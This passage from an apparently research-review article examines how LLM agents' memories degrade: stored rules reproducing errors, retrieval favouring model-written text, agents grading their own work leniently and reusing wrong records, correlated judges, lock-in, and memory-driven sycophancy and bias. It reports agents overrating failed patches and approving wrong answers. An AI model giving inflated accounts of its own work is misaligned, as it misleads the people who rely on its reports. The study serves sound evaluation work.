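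A more direct test varied only whether the agent kept the guidance for later retrieval after each task. Keeping it lowered success on ALFWorld from 54.7 to 26.7 percent with Llama and from 96.0 to 92.7 percent with Qwen. On WebShop, success fell by 12.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. Error reproduction need not be the reason, because directly reusing a faulty rule, or a sound rule in the wrong situation, would produce the same result.

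The evidence that errors reproduce is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if success was at least 5 percentage points lower in tasks where the agent retrieved it than in other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules derived from trajectories that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too. However, the agent may retrieve both the old rule and its successor mainly on hard tasks, which would make both look harmful. The researchers do not claim a causal effect. Even if the effect is causal, Anti-Persistence would not fully prevent it, because its temporary guidance still shapes the trajectories it stores.

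With Qwen on WebShop, having GPT-5.5 review each new rule before it was stored raised the success rate of the rules-only memory from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

### Do search methods prefer text written by models?

If search methods ranked model-written text above equally relevant human text, an agent's own records would have an advantage over documentation written by people. In the first round of Chen, He and colleagues' simulation, the collection held five model-written answers to each question. These answers took 81 to 86 percent of the top five places with the embedding model BGE, depending on the dataset, and 20 to 58 percent with the word-matching formula BM25. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50.

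These figures do not establish a preference for the models' style, because the models wrote their answers for the same questions that the search used, and those answers may have been more relevant. The number of answers also matters. If each of the five models adds one answer per question in every round, ten rounds produce 50 answers per question, enough to fill the top 50.

Dai and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing human passages with versions that a model had rewritten without changing the meaning. They reported that embedding-based search favoured the rewritten versions, an effect they named source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four embedding models on two datasets, but noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages marked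 as relevant. They then tested models at earlier stages of training. Their scores range from −200, if only model-written passages rank well, to +200, if only human ones do. The embedding model Contriever scored about +20 and +18 on the two datasets before the MS MARCO training and −26 and −23 after it. The preference therefore comes from a particular kind of training, not from embedding-based search itself.

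Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 embedding models on 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. All five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text on every dataset. General-purpose embedding models, which agent memories often use, varied widely. GTE favoured model-written text on 13 datasets, BCE favoured human text on 12, and BGE was evenly split. The researchers suggest that passages labelled relevant tend to be more fluent and specific than others, so training on these labels rewards qualities that model-written text also tends to have.

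Source bias matters only if a memory store mixes human-written and model-written text. For example, some embedding models may rank an engineer's note that recommends closing connections below the agent's own records about time limits. If the agent wrote every record, as in the monthly timeout example, source bias gives none of them an advantage, and the copies crowd out the alternative through similarity alone.

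## What happens when an agent grades its own memories?

In the coding example, tests supplied the credit scores. Now suppose the application has no tests for slow pages. After each repair, the agent rereads the bug report and its own change, decides whether the bug is fixed, and stores that verdict with the record. The verdict is a self-grade, a credit score that the agent, or a closely related model, assigns without knowing the right answer.

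A self-grade acts as a reward because it steers what the agent does next. If the agent ranks records by credit, it is more likely to retrieve one with a good grade. If it ranks by similarity alone, the grade can still matter, because the model may read it next to the record and treat a repair marked "successful" as an example to follow. But the mistakes in self-grades are systematic. A model that wrongly treats a higher time limit as a cure for slow pages will propose that repair and then approve it for the same reason.

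### How often agents approve their own mistakes

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues measured this problem in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. They write r_i for the self-grade of record i and U_i for its true value, which is 1 if the record is right and 0 if it is wrong. The self-grade bias is the difference:

$$b_i = r_i - U_i$$

With yes-or-no grades, the bias is 1 for a wrong answer that the agent approved, −1 for a right answer that it rejected, and 0 otherwise. Leniency is the share of its wrong answers that the agent approves:

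$$\ell = \Pr(r_i = 1 \mid U_i = 0)$$

The researchers had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers, and only then compared the grades with the truth. All three models approved a large share of their wrong answers: 31 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 41 percent for the larger GPT-5.4. The procedure for establishing the truth differed between the models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

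How much harm a given leniency does depends on how often the agent is right. Take an agent that gets only 10 of 100 hard questions right and approves 9 of those 10. With a leniency of 31 percent, it also approves about 28 wrong answers, so three quarters of the records it trusts are wrong. One set of 300 records in the study was worse still: the model had approved 144 of them, and only 15 of the 144 were right. (This implies a leniency of at least 45 percent, so the 31 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 cannot describe the same records.)

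Coding agents are lenient too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, running on the same model, read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct, but could not run the code.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
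| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made them stricter. The share of failing patches that they rated at least 70 percent likely to work fell from 72 to 45 percent. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so it was no better at telling them apart. Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the leniency. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

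### How a good grade spreads a wrong record

Leniency alone would only leave some wrong labels in the store. Asadolahi and colleagues use the name Echo Gap for the case where those labels also affect reuse. It has two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0$$

Here n_i is the number of times the agent reuses record i. The left-hand condition means that the agent overrates its wrong records on average. The right-hand condition means that the agent reuses the most overrated of its wrong records most often. The researchers found that both conditions hold in stores that rank records by grade. The covariance is expected there, because ranking by grade produces it. The size of the effect is more interesting, and the paper derives it for two channels.

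The retrieval channel works through the ranking. Suppose the agent picks records at random with probabilities that rise with their stored grade Q_i, according to the softmax rule:

$$\pi_i \propto e^{Q_i/T}$$

The temperature T controls how strongly grades affect retrieval, and as it approaches zero the agent always retrieves the record with the highest grade. Suppose the store holds 100 records, 10 of them wrong, and T is 0.5. With accurate grades, each right record has a weight of e², or about 7.4, and each wrong one has a weight of 1. The wrong records then have 10/675 of the total weight and account for about 1.5 percent of retrievals. If the agent grades the wrong records as highly as the right ones, all 100 have the same weight and the wrong ones account for 10 percent of retrievals, nearly seven times as much. Relying more heavily on grades increases both the benefit when they are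 accurate and the harm when they are inflated. At a temperature of 0.25, the wrong records' share would rise almost fiftyfold, from 0.2 to 10 percent.

The trust channel operates even when the agent doesn't rank records by grade. Suppose the agent retrieves by similarity alone, and all 100 records come up equally often. Using invented rates, suppose the model follows 60 percent of the retrieved records marked as successes and 20 percent of those marked as failures. Marking the wrong records as successes instead of failures doesn't change which records the agent retrieves, but it triples how often the model follows a wrong one. Wrong records then make up 10 percent of the records the model follows, up from under 4 percent. So switching a memory store to plain similarity search removes the ranking loop, but inflated grades can still do harm.

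### What happens when the agent writes back

The channels describe a fixed store. In a working agent, the answers that wrong records inspire become records themselves, and the same lenient grader decides which of them to trust. Asadolahi and colleagues model this with p, the share of trusted records that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks rises with p:

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$$

The baseline e₀ is the error rate when no trusted record is wrong, and the coupling κ measures how strongly wrong records lead the agent astray. (The error rate cannot exceed 1.) The grader approves a share ℓ of the wrong answers and a share s, its sensitivity, of the right ones. Among newly trusted records, the wrong share is therefore

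$$q(p) = \frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + (1-e(p))\,s}$$

The store gradually comes to resemble its new additions, and it stops changing at the fixed point where q(p) = p.

This example uses illustrative values for baseline error (0.4), leniency (0.4) and sensitivity (0.9), and a coupling (κ) of 0.38, roughly what the researchers measured in a real agent. Without feedback (κ = 0), 23 percent of the trusted records are wrong. With feedback, those wrong records raise the error rate from 40 to 49 percent, so 30 percent of the next additions are wrong, which raises the error rate again. The process settles with 33 percent of the trusted records wrong and an error rate of 53 percent.

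In this example the loop makes the store worse only up to a point, and unlike in a Pólya urn, the end state doesn't depend on early luck. But if the coupling κ exceeds about 0.63, with the other illustrative values unchanged, the store keeps getting worse until it is completely wrong.

The measured coupling comes from BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved four past episodes by similarity and saw the grades it had given itself. It failed on 32 percent of questions when none of the four was a wrong answer it had approved, and on 61 percent when all four were. The slope was similar for easy, moderate and hard questions, which rules out the explanation that hard questions come with worse records. But a model that failed on similar questions will probably fail on a new one too, with or without a memory,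 so the true effect of the records could be well below 0.38.

Asadolahi and colleagues also put the values measured on BIRD into the model (baseline error 0.32, leniency 0.76, sensitivity 0.90). It predicts that 45 percent of the trusted store is wrong. The actual figure was 42 percent, and the model without feedback gives 28 percent. This is not strong support for the loop, because all the inputs come from the same run as the outcome. Once the agent's overall error rate of 46 percent is known, the leniency and sensitivity give 42 percent by arithmetic, whatever caused the errors. The 28 percent is also an odd benchmark, because it assumes that the agent would fail on only 32 percent of questions without the loop. The same agent without any memory failed on 47.6 percent. If the grader had treated that agent's answers the same way, about 43 percent of the approved ones would have been wrong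 without any feedback.

The model also assumes one pool of records and one kind of task, so it cannot represent a real store that is reliable for common bugs but unreliable for rare ones. It holds leniency constant, although a grader that sees several approved precedents for a repair might approve the next one more readily. The model is useful for explaining how grading errors can compound, but is little help in estimating how much they do.

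### Why a second opinion helps so little

Lowering every grade by the same amount would not help, because the records would stay in the same order. Any formula that uses only the grade must treat two records with equal grades alike, even if one is right and the other wrong. Correcting the store requires new information about each record, and the obvious source is another model.

Let V_i be the checker's score for record i and ν_i = V_i − U_i its error. Moving the stored grade a fraction α of the way towards the checker's score changes the bias to

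$$b_i' = (1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\,\nu_i$$

If the checker makes exactly the mistakes that the self-grader made, ν_i equals b_i and nothing changes, however large the step. The paper therefore makes an Error-Independence Assumption, which says that a useful checker must track the truth and that its errors must not be correlated with the self-grade bias. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a checker which reproduces the bias in full and adds errors of its own makes the bias vary more from record to record. They call independence a necessary condition, but the proof does not establish that. A checker that reproduces half of each error and makes no others would still halve the bias, even though its errors are correlated with it.

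Several checkers were tried on the Claude Haiku 4.5 records. Before any correction, the stored grades had a 0.22 correlation with the truth. Applying the same correction rule with the true answers raised the correlation to 0.97. In the table, self-consistency means answering the question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade bias | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Grade–truth correlation after correction |
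|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The larger GPT models had more factual knowledge, but they tended to be wrong about the same records as Claude, even though a different company had trained them. Self-consistency's errors were independent of the bias, but it was barely better than guessing. Only the check against evidence did well on both accuracy and independence from the bias. Among the 144 approved records, it downgraded 123 of the 129 wrong ones and none of the 15 right ones. Facts that can be looked up are a favourable case because the retrieved documents may contain the answer, whereas a coding agent cannot look up whether its repair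 works.

Nor did combining the GPT models help much, because the errors of the two strongest had a correlation of 0.69. When all three agreed, they were right only 21 percent of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined the same problem with nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation φ̄ between the errors of k judges into a number of independent votes:

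$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 amount to 2.18 effective votes. Adding any number of similar judges would raise this only to about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best single member 71.8 percent, and on two related datasets the best member beat the panel. Kohli's items included many on which people disagree, so the judges may share fewer errors on clearer questions, but a test in which judges chose the better of two responses gave nearly the same number of effective votes.

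### Correcting a database agent's grades

For the BIRD agent, Asadolahi and colleagues built a correction called LUCID, which uses evidence from running the query. It downgrades a record if the query crashes, times out, gives different results when repeated, or returns nothing for a question that should have an answer. It also downgrades a record if the query searches for a name or other text that is not in the question, since the agent may have copied that text from an unrelated record. LUCID does not use the correct answer, make extra model calls or change the content of the records.

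These signs miss many wrong records, because most wrong queries run without trouble. But about 90 percent of the records that LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with about 46 percent of all records. If downgrading a wrong record does as much good as downgrading a correct one does harm, the correction helps overall whenever more than half of the flagged records are wrong.

The researchers ran the agent with two different orders of the questions.

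| Agent | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory still beat no memory by 1.6 points, although the grader approved 76 percent of the agent's wrong answers. The correction added another 2.9 points on average, or about 44 questions out of 1,534, so the inflated grades had reduced the benefit of the agent's memory.

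This comparison is much better evidence for the trust channel than the fitted model. The two agents with memory used the same prompts, questions and similarity search, and differed only in the grades attached to the records. The gain must have come from the model treating a record differently once its grade had changed, and from the later effects of storing the resulting answers. The size of the gain is uncertain because it was 1.9 points with one order and 3.9 with the other, and because BIRD is a single benchmark on which running the query reveals a fair number of mistakes.

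### When self-graded memory works well

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from self-judged episodes. The agent uses the same model to attempt each task and to judge the attempt. It then writes short lessons, drawing strategies from attempts it considers successful and warnings from those it considers failures. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, this memory raised the success rate by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points with three models. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, it raised the rate from 34.2 to 38.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0 to 57.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

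The judge was right 72.7 percent of the time on the shopping tasks. To test how much its errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with true ones, then flipped some at random. Success rates were similar whether 70, 80 or 90 percent of the verdicts were correct, and somewhat higher when all were.

The simulation shows that a memory can tolerate random grading errors, but it leaves out the correlated errors that self-grading produces. Random flips fall on different strategies each time, so a bad strategy that passes once will probably fail the next check, whereas a judge that shares the agent's misconception approves the same bad strategy every time. This correlation is also what made the second opinions above so ineffective. The objection doesn't apply to the gains with the real judge, and like the BIRD results, they show that self-graded memory can be better than none.

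ReasoningBank's design may also limit the damage. It retrieves memories by similarity alone, so grades cannot affect the ranking, and it instructs the agent to discuss whether each lesson applies before acting on it. Lessons from failed attempts also help. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 49.7 percent of the time with lessons from both successes and failures, compared with 46.5 percent with lessons from successes only. But a grade still decides whether an episode becomes a recommendation or a warning, so grades can still influence what the agent trusts.

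Self-assessment sometimes leaves an agent worse off than having no memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested ACE, a system that keeps a growing list of strategies and revises it after each task. On FiNER, which asks a model to label figures in financial documents, accuracy was 70.7 percent without the list. With the list, it fell to 67.3 percent when ACE had no correct answers to learn from and rose to 76.7 percent when it had them. But on a set of financial calculations, ACE improved accuracy from 67.5 to 78.5 percent without correct answers. Also without them, it raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.5 percent on AppWorld, where agents write code that operates everyday apps and can see whether the code runs. Grading errors are not the only possible cause of the losses. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports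 that repeated rewriting can also damage a memory.

An agent's own model can be a strict judge if it looks at the right evidence. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own grading criteria before starting work. It then applied them to the agent's account of what it did and to the state the agent left behind, such as the entries in a booking database. In single runs on four sets of tasks, these judges passed between 6 and 64 percent of tasks, while the agent had succeeded on 66 to 90 percent. They passed at most ten wrong attempts per set. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to open the sales page and time it instead of rereading the patch.

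Such strictness would be a poor basis for a memory, because most good repairs would be marked as failures. Asgari and colleagues used the judges mainly to decide when the agent should try again. A rejected attempt got one retry, which replaced the original only if the judges clearly preferred it. In five repeated comparisons, the full system beat the same agent without judges or memory by an average of 7.8 points. Removing the retry lowered the success rate every time, also by an average of 7.8 points. Removing the memory lowered it by an average of 6.4 points, but in two of the five comparisons the agent did better without it.

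## Does reusing memory make an agent's behaviour narrower?

Most of the experiments so far measured how often an agent succeeds. The success rate can fall for many reasons, and it can rise while the agent's behaviour narrows. To find out whether memory narrows behaviour, researchers have to look at what the agent does.

Suppose the coding agent raised the time limit in nine of its last ten timeout repairs. It may have learned that this works best, or it may be locked into this repair and no longer trying better ones. Or the tasks may have been alike. If nine of the ten reports concerned the same slow page, an agent with no memory might have made much the same repairs.

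Comparing an agent with the same agent without memory controls for the tasks and the model's own habits. Testing the repair the agent neglected then distinguishes learning from lock-in. Few studies include both checks.

### A maze with a better room

*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons in a maze of 25 rooms. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, saw only a description of its current room and the exits, and had 20 episodes of ten steps each. One version started every episode afresh. The other used Reflexion, which added the agent's written reflections on earlier episodes to its prompt.

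The Reflexion agent settled on a route that reliably earned a reward of 40. It never found a room worth 80, which the memoryless agent sometimes reached, and its visits were heavily concentrated in one corridor. Both agents faced the same maze and a better route existed, so this is lock-in. But the Reflexion agent also had the higher average reward, so an agent can be locked in and still do better than it would without a memory.

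Reflexion reuses written reflections but does not rank them by past success, so the result is evidence about memory reuse, not about a ranking loop. It does have a content loop, because each reflection shapes the next episode and therefore the next reflection. In the coding example, record B is already in the store and only needs to be retrieved, but in the maze the Reflexion agent had no reflection about the room worth 80, so reordering its memory would not have led it there.

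The researchers ran the same comparison on three text adventure games, with 50 episodes per game. In most cases, Reflexion again had a higher average and a lower maximum than the memoryless agent.

### Final scores in games and on websites

Li, Yang and colleagues compared average scores on a wider set of nine text games, using the last five of 50 episodes. Reflexion beat the memoryless agent on all nine, with the smallest margin on Zork3 (3.0 against 2.8) and the largest on Detective (144 against 70). On Zork3, Pentari and Ztuu, Reflexion got the same score in all five episodes, although at least one other method averaged more on each game. On Pentari, it scored 10 every time, while the best method averaged 46. Constant scores suggest a fixed routine, but different actions can earn the same score.

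The published averages and spreads are consistent with a single run per game, so small differences mean little. The advantage also depended on the model. In the three games tested with GPT-5-mini, Reflexion was slightly ahead on one, tied on another and behind on the third.

They then tested the agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the table gives average success over the last three attempts. Instead of reflections, the transcript agent kept the full record of past episodes in its prompt and dropped the oldest episodes when space ran out.

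| Type of website | No memory | Transcripts | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 34.7% | 39.1% | 34.1% |
| Reddit | 45.7% | 53.8% | 36.2% |
| GitLab | 36.3% | 53.9% | 50.8% |
| Content management | 44.8% | 53.2% | 46.7% |
| Maps | 56.3% | 55.2% | 54.2% |
| All tasks | 42.3% | 50.5% | 44.3% |

Reflections raised the agent's success rate substantially on GitLab and clearly lowered it on Reddit. Transcripts raised the success rate on Reddit, so memory as such was not the problem there. Repeating a routine from earlier attempts at the same task cannot fully explain the harm either, because the agent still did worse than the memoryless agent (34.9 against 44.5 percent) when it had reflections only from other tasks. It may have carried one narrow routine from task to task, or its reflections may have contained bad advice. Success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

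### Does the pattern hold in other games?

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark with the same lead author, had different results. It consists of 20 text games with unfamiliar rules, such as an office where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Scores are percentages of a reference score for each game, usually the best possible one. Averaged over three models, Reflexion raised the mean score from 33.0 to 41.2 and the best score per run from 52.3 to 60.0. Only one method, which stores workflows from successful episodes and ignores failures, had a higher mean but a lower best score than the memoryless agent. Both differences were under two points.

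Run length may explain part of the disagreement. The new games allowed five or ten episodes, compared with 50 in the older text games, and an agent that behaves inconsistently is more likely to find a better strategy when it has more attempts. If a memoryless agent finds one in 5 percent of its episodes, it has a 23 percent chance of doing so at least once in five episodes and a 92 percent chance in 50. An agent locked into one strategy gains nothing from the extra attempts. The two studies also used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement too.

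Individual runs do show lock-in. In GemForge, players combine ingredients into increasingly valuable gems, and the best possible score is 791. After one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 concluded that it should never combine third-tier gems, treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan that scored 426. In another run, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt between episodes responded to a single failure by banning whole classes of combinations the agent had never tried. The agent scored 83 in each of the last three episodes. An early failure has a similar effect under the greedy rule, but the written rule is worse because it also excludes options that have never failed.

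Li, Qiu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are. For games that repeat exactly, they also scored the similarity of actions in consecutive episodes from 0 to 1. The average was 0.66 for agents on Claude Opus 5 and 0.54 for the three best human players of each game. But the agents' average includes the version without memory, so the difference may come more from the model's tendencies than from its memory.

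Changing the games between episodes helps to show whether an agent has learned a rule or is just repeating itself. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. An agent running on GPT-5 Mini served the dish in the same menu position at every banquet in three of its five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. The agent needed to remember what the successful dishes had in common, because repeating a position that had worked would have been sensible only if the menu had stayed the same.

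### Early commitment with the evidence in view

An agent may commit to one option too early even when it can see all its past results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 percent of the time. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each helper and how well each had done. Each of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, completed 30 runs of 50 rounds.

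In most runs the models chose one helper almost every time, and in some runs it was the worse one. This mistake is partly excusable, because even after 25 trials of each helper, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of 14 percentage points, larger than the true difference of 10. But the models committed to one within the first few rounds, when they had hardly any evidence. A standard algorithm that gives less-tested options a bonus mostly favoured the better helper.

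This is direct evidence of lock-in, and closer to a ranking loop than the Reflexion experiments are, because past success influences which option the agent tries next. However, the history was in the model's context, and the model made the choice itself. The result suggests that showing an agent the credit scores of its records would not alone make it test the neglected ones.

An agent's narrow behaviour may also have little to do with memory. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents explored poorly even when they had no task to complete. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) concludes that weak exploration, more than retrieval from memory, limits what agents learn about an environment. Both papers point to an emphasis on completing tasks, which gives agents little reason to explore.

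*The Memory Curse* (2026) provides better evidence that the content of a memory matters. In games where agents can cooperate or exploit each other, longer histories often trapped them in cycles of retaliation. The researchers altered the remembered history, among other interventions, and traced the problem mainly to the build-up of negative content rather than the length of the text. These cycles are poor routines that persist, but they persist partly because other players retaliate, which an agent working alone doesn't face.

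### Characters whose lives repeat

*AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), from a company that builds artificial companions, describes a similar problem called "self-locking", in which a simulated character keeps having new experiences but they fall into the same few patterns. Over three simulated years, the character's opportunities stayed pending, new events took place in familiar settings, and people returned to give the same kind of advice, but the relationships didn't develop.

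In a quantitative test, eight language models each generated 40 days in the life of one character, with five events a day. Between 95.2 and 97.6 percent of events fell into a category of action that had already occurred. These high percentages are not very striking, because the classification produced only ten or eleven categories per model, and once each had appeared, every further event counted as a repetition.

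When events were grouped more finely by theme, 79 to 88 percent were repetition, meaning they did not introduce a new theme. For example, 24 themes in 200 events give 88 percent. This share tends to rise as a run gets longer, as it would for a person with regular habits, so the rate at which new themes appeared is more informative. Claude introduced 11 new themes in the first ten days and 2 in the last ten, while Gemini's count fell only from 15 to 8.

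The test does not show that memory caused the repetition. A generator that the paper describes as having no runtime feedback repeated themes in 88.0 percent of events. The full system, with memory and summaries on but the company's undisclosed remedy off, repeated them in 61.8 percent. The full run had fewer events, which lowers its figure somewhat, but a harmful effect of memory should have raised it. The comparison had only one run per condition.

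### Preferences that spread to unrelated tasks

An agent's behaviour can also narrow when it applies one stored preference to many different tasks. If a writing assistant has stored that its user likes sailing, it may set stories about office life or medieval kings on boats. A workshop version of *Recalling Too Well* tested this with three memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. Creative outputs matched irrelevant stored preferences 87 to 91 percent of the time with a memory system, compared with 47 to 55 percent when the model read the earlier conversation instead. Both conditions contained the preference, so the way the systems stored or presented it must have increased its influence.

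In the full paper, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) leave out the creative test and concentrate on users' mistaken beliefs. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7 percent of cases after reading the conversation, and in 18.1 to 41.2 percent with the memory systems. They attribute the increase mainly to the extraction step, which can keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. Accurate memories also changed answers. When the stored belief was right and the model had at first been wrong, it switched to the right answer in 72 to 87 percent of the moral cases. As in experience-following, answers shifted towards whatever the memory contained.

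Zep, which makes one of the tested systems, objects that the experiment replaced the live conversation with memories, which no vendor recommends. This is a fair reason to question the size of the effect, though Zep has an obvious interest in the result. A study of real use supports the direction of the effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used two weeks of context from 38 users and found that agreement increased most when the model was given a stored user profile. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* reports that stored traits such as impatience also changed how agents used tools when the traits were irrelevant.

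The same tendency can affect which job candidates get noticed. *From Personalization to Prejudice* (Gharat, Agrawal and Patro, 2025) simulated 1,000 recruiters whose past shortlists favoured men or women. An agent searched for 20 candidates, then reordered them using a summary of the recruiter's history. The researchers measured men's share of attention, giving more weight to higher positions.

In the clearest test, the agent started with ten men and ten women. Using memory to reorder them raised the men's share from 53 to 58 percent for recruiters who had shortlisted men, and lowered it from 52 to 40 percent for recruiters who had shortlisted women. When memory also shaped the search, the men's final share was 69 percent for the first group and 21 percent for the second.

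But memory did not always increase the imbalance. For recruiters who had shortlisted men, a plain search without memory gave men 83 percent of the attention, more than the fully personalised agent did. Gharat and colleagues expect the bias to persist as new selections enter the memory, but they did not write the agent's selections back and repeat the search.

### Observed and inferred narrowing

Only the maze experiment recorded the agent's behaviour over repeated episodes, compared it with a version without memory, and included an option known to be better. It is good evidence that reusing memory can cause lock-in, but it covers one small environment. In the new games, Reflexion improved both average and best scores. The experiment with two helpers showed lock-in directly, but it did not use a memory store.

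We can only infer narrowing from Reflexion's drop in accuracy on Reddit. The error propagation that Xiong and colleagues measured is also indirect evidence, since an agent can repeat its errors while trying as many strategies as before. None of the experiments in this section tested a store that ranks records by past success. A test would need at least three copies of one agent working through the same tasks: one without memory, one that retrieves by similarity alone, and one that also ranks records by past success. If the third copy tried fewer strategies than the second and missed repairs known to be better, the ranking loop would be the likely cause.

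## How can harmful narrowing be detected?

If an owner suspects that a coding agent has stopped trying better repairs, they can start with its retrieval log, which lists the records that reached the model's context for each task. The log is enough to measure how concentrated retrieval is. To find out what causes the concentration and whether it does harm, the owner has to change something about the memory and compare results.

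### Measuring concentration in the log

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of stored records that the agent retrieved at least once in a given period. Coverage counts a record retrieved once the same as one retrieved a thousand times, so it misses a single dominant record. The Gini coefficient does register dominance, and so do two measures based on p_i, record i's share of all retrievals. One is entropy:

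$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 if one record gets every retrieval and ln n if n records get equal shares. The other measure, the effective number of records, is easier to interpret:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If ten records share the retrievals equally, the effective number is 10. Now suppose that, of 100 retrievals, one record gets 55 and the other nine get 5 each. The squared shares are 0.3025 for the first record and 0.0025 for each of the others. They add up to 0.325, so the effective number is about 3.1, and retrieval is about as concentrated as if the agent used three records equally. The entropy is 1.68, the same as for 5.3 equally used records. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the effective number reacts mainly to a dominant record, while entropy reacts more to the loss of rarely used ones.

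The Gini coefficient can mislead when an agent saves a record after every task, since it can rise just because the store has grown. It is 0.45 for the ten records in the example. Adding 90 records that the agent never retrieved raises it to 0.945, while the effective number stays at 3.1. The earlier prediction that the Gini coefficient will rise under a ranking loop should therefore be tested on a fixed set of records, or the effective number should be used instead.

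The effective number also depends on k. If an agent retrieves four different records per task, no record can account for more than a quarter of all retrievals, so the effective number never falls below 4. Short periods contain fewer retrievals and tend to give lower values, so comparisons over time should use equal numbers of retrievals. The measure is also more useful when calculated separately for each kind of task. An agent that always uses one record for each of 20 equally common kinds of bug has an effective number of 20 overall, but only 1 within each kind.

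### Measuring sameness in the content

Suppose the agent retrieves record A and its copies A2, A3 and A4 equally often. The effective number of records is 4, but all four contain the same recommendation, to raise the time limit. If the owner groups the records by strategy and applies the same formula to the groups, the result is 1. A developer or a language model has to judge which repairs count as the same.

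Mean pairwise similarity requires no grouping. For the n records that the agent wrote in one period, it is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

If this average rises from one period to the next, the agent's new records are becoming more alike. The vectors should represent the repairs, not the bug reports, because a month with many similar bugs would otherwise raise the average even if the agent repaired each one differently.

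It is also useful to compare the agent's share of retrieved records with its share of the store. If engineers' notes make up 40 percent of the store but only 10 percent of retrievals, the agent's own records are overrepresented. Copying or source bias could be the cause, but records of past bugs may also match new bug reports better than general notes do. If the agent wrote the entire store, both shares are always 100 percent, so the comparison can't detect narrowing.

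### What the log cannot settle

Similar tasks and hubs can concentrate retrieval without any loop, so none of these measures can show that a loop exists.

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) considers a prediction model inside a search engine. It defines feedback as the difference between the model's current prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any earlier predictions. A log contains only the current prediction, so it doesn't show this difference. The paper also notes that today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, whether or not today's influence tomorrow's. Similarly, a record that the agent retrieved often in May will probably be retrieved often in June if the same bugs keep coming up, even without feedback.

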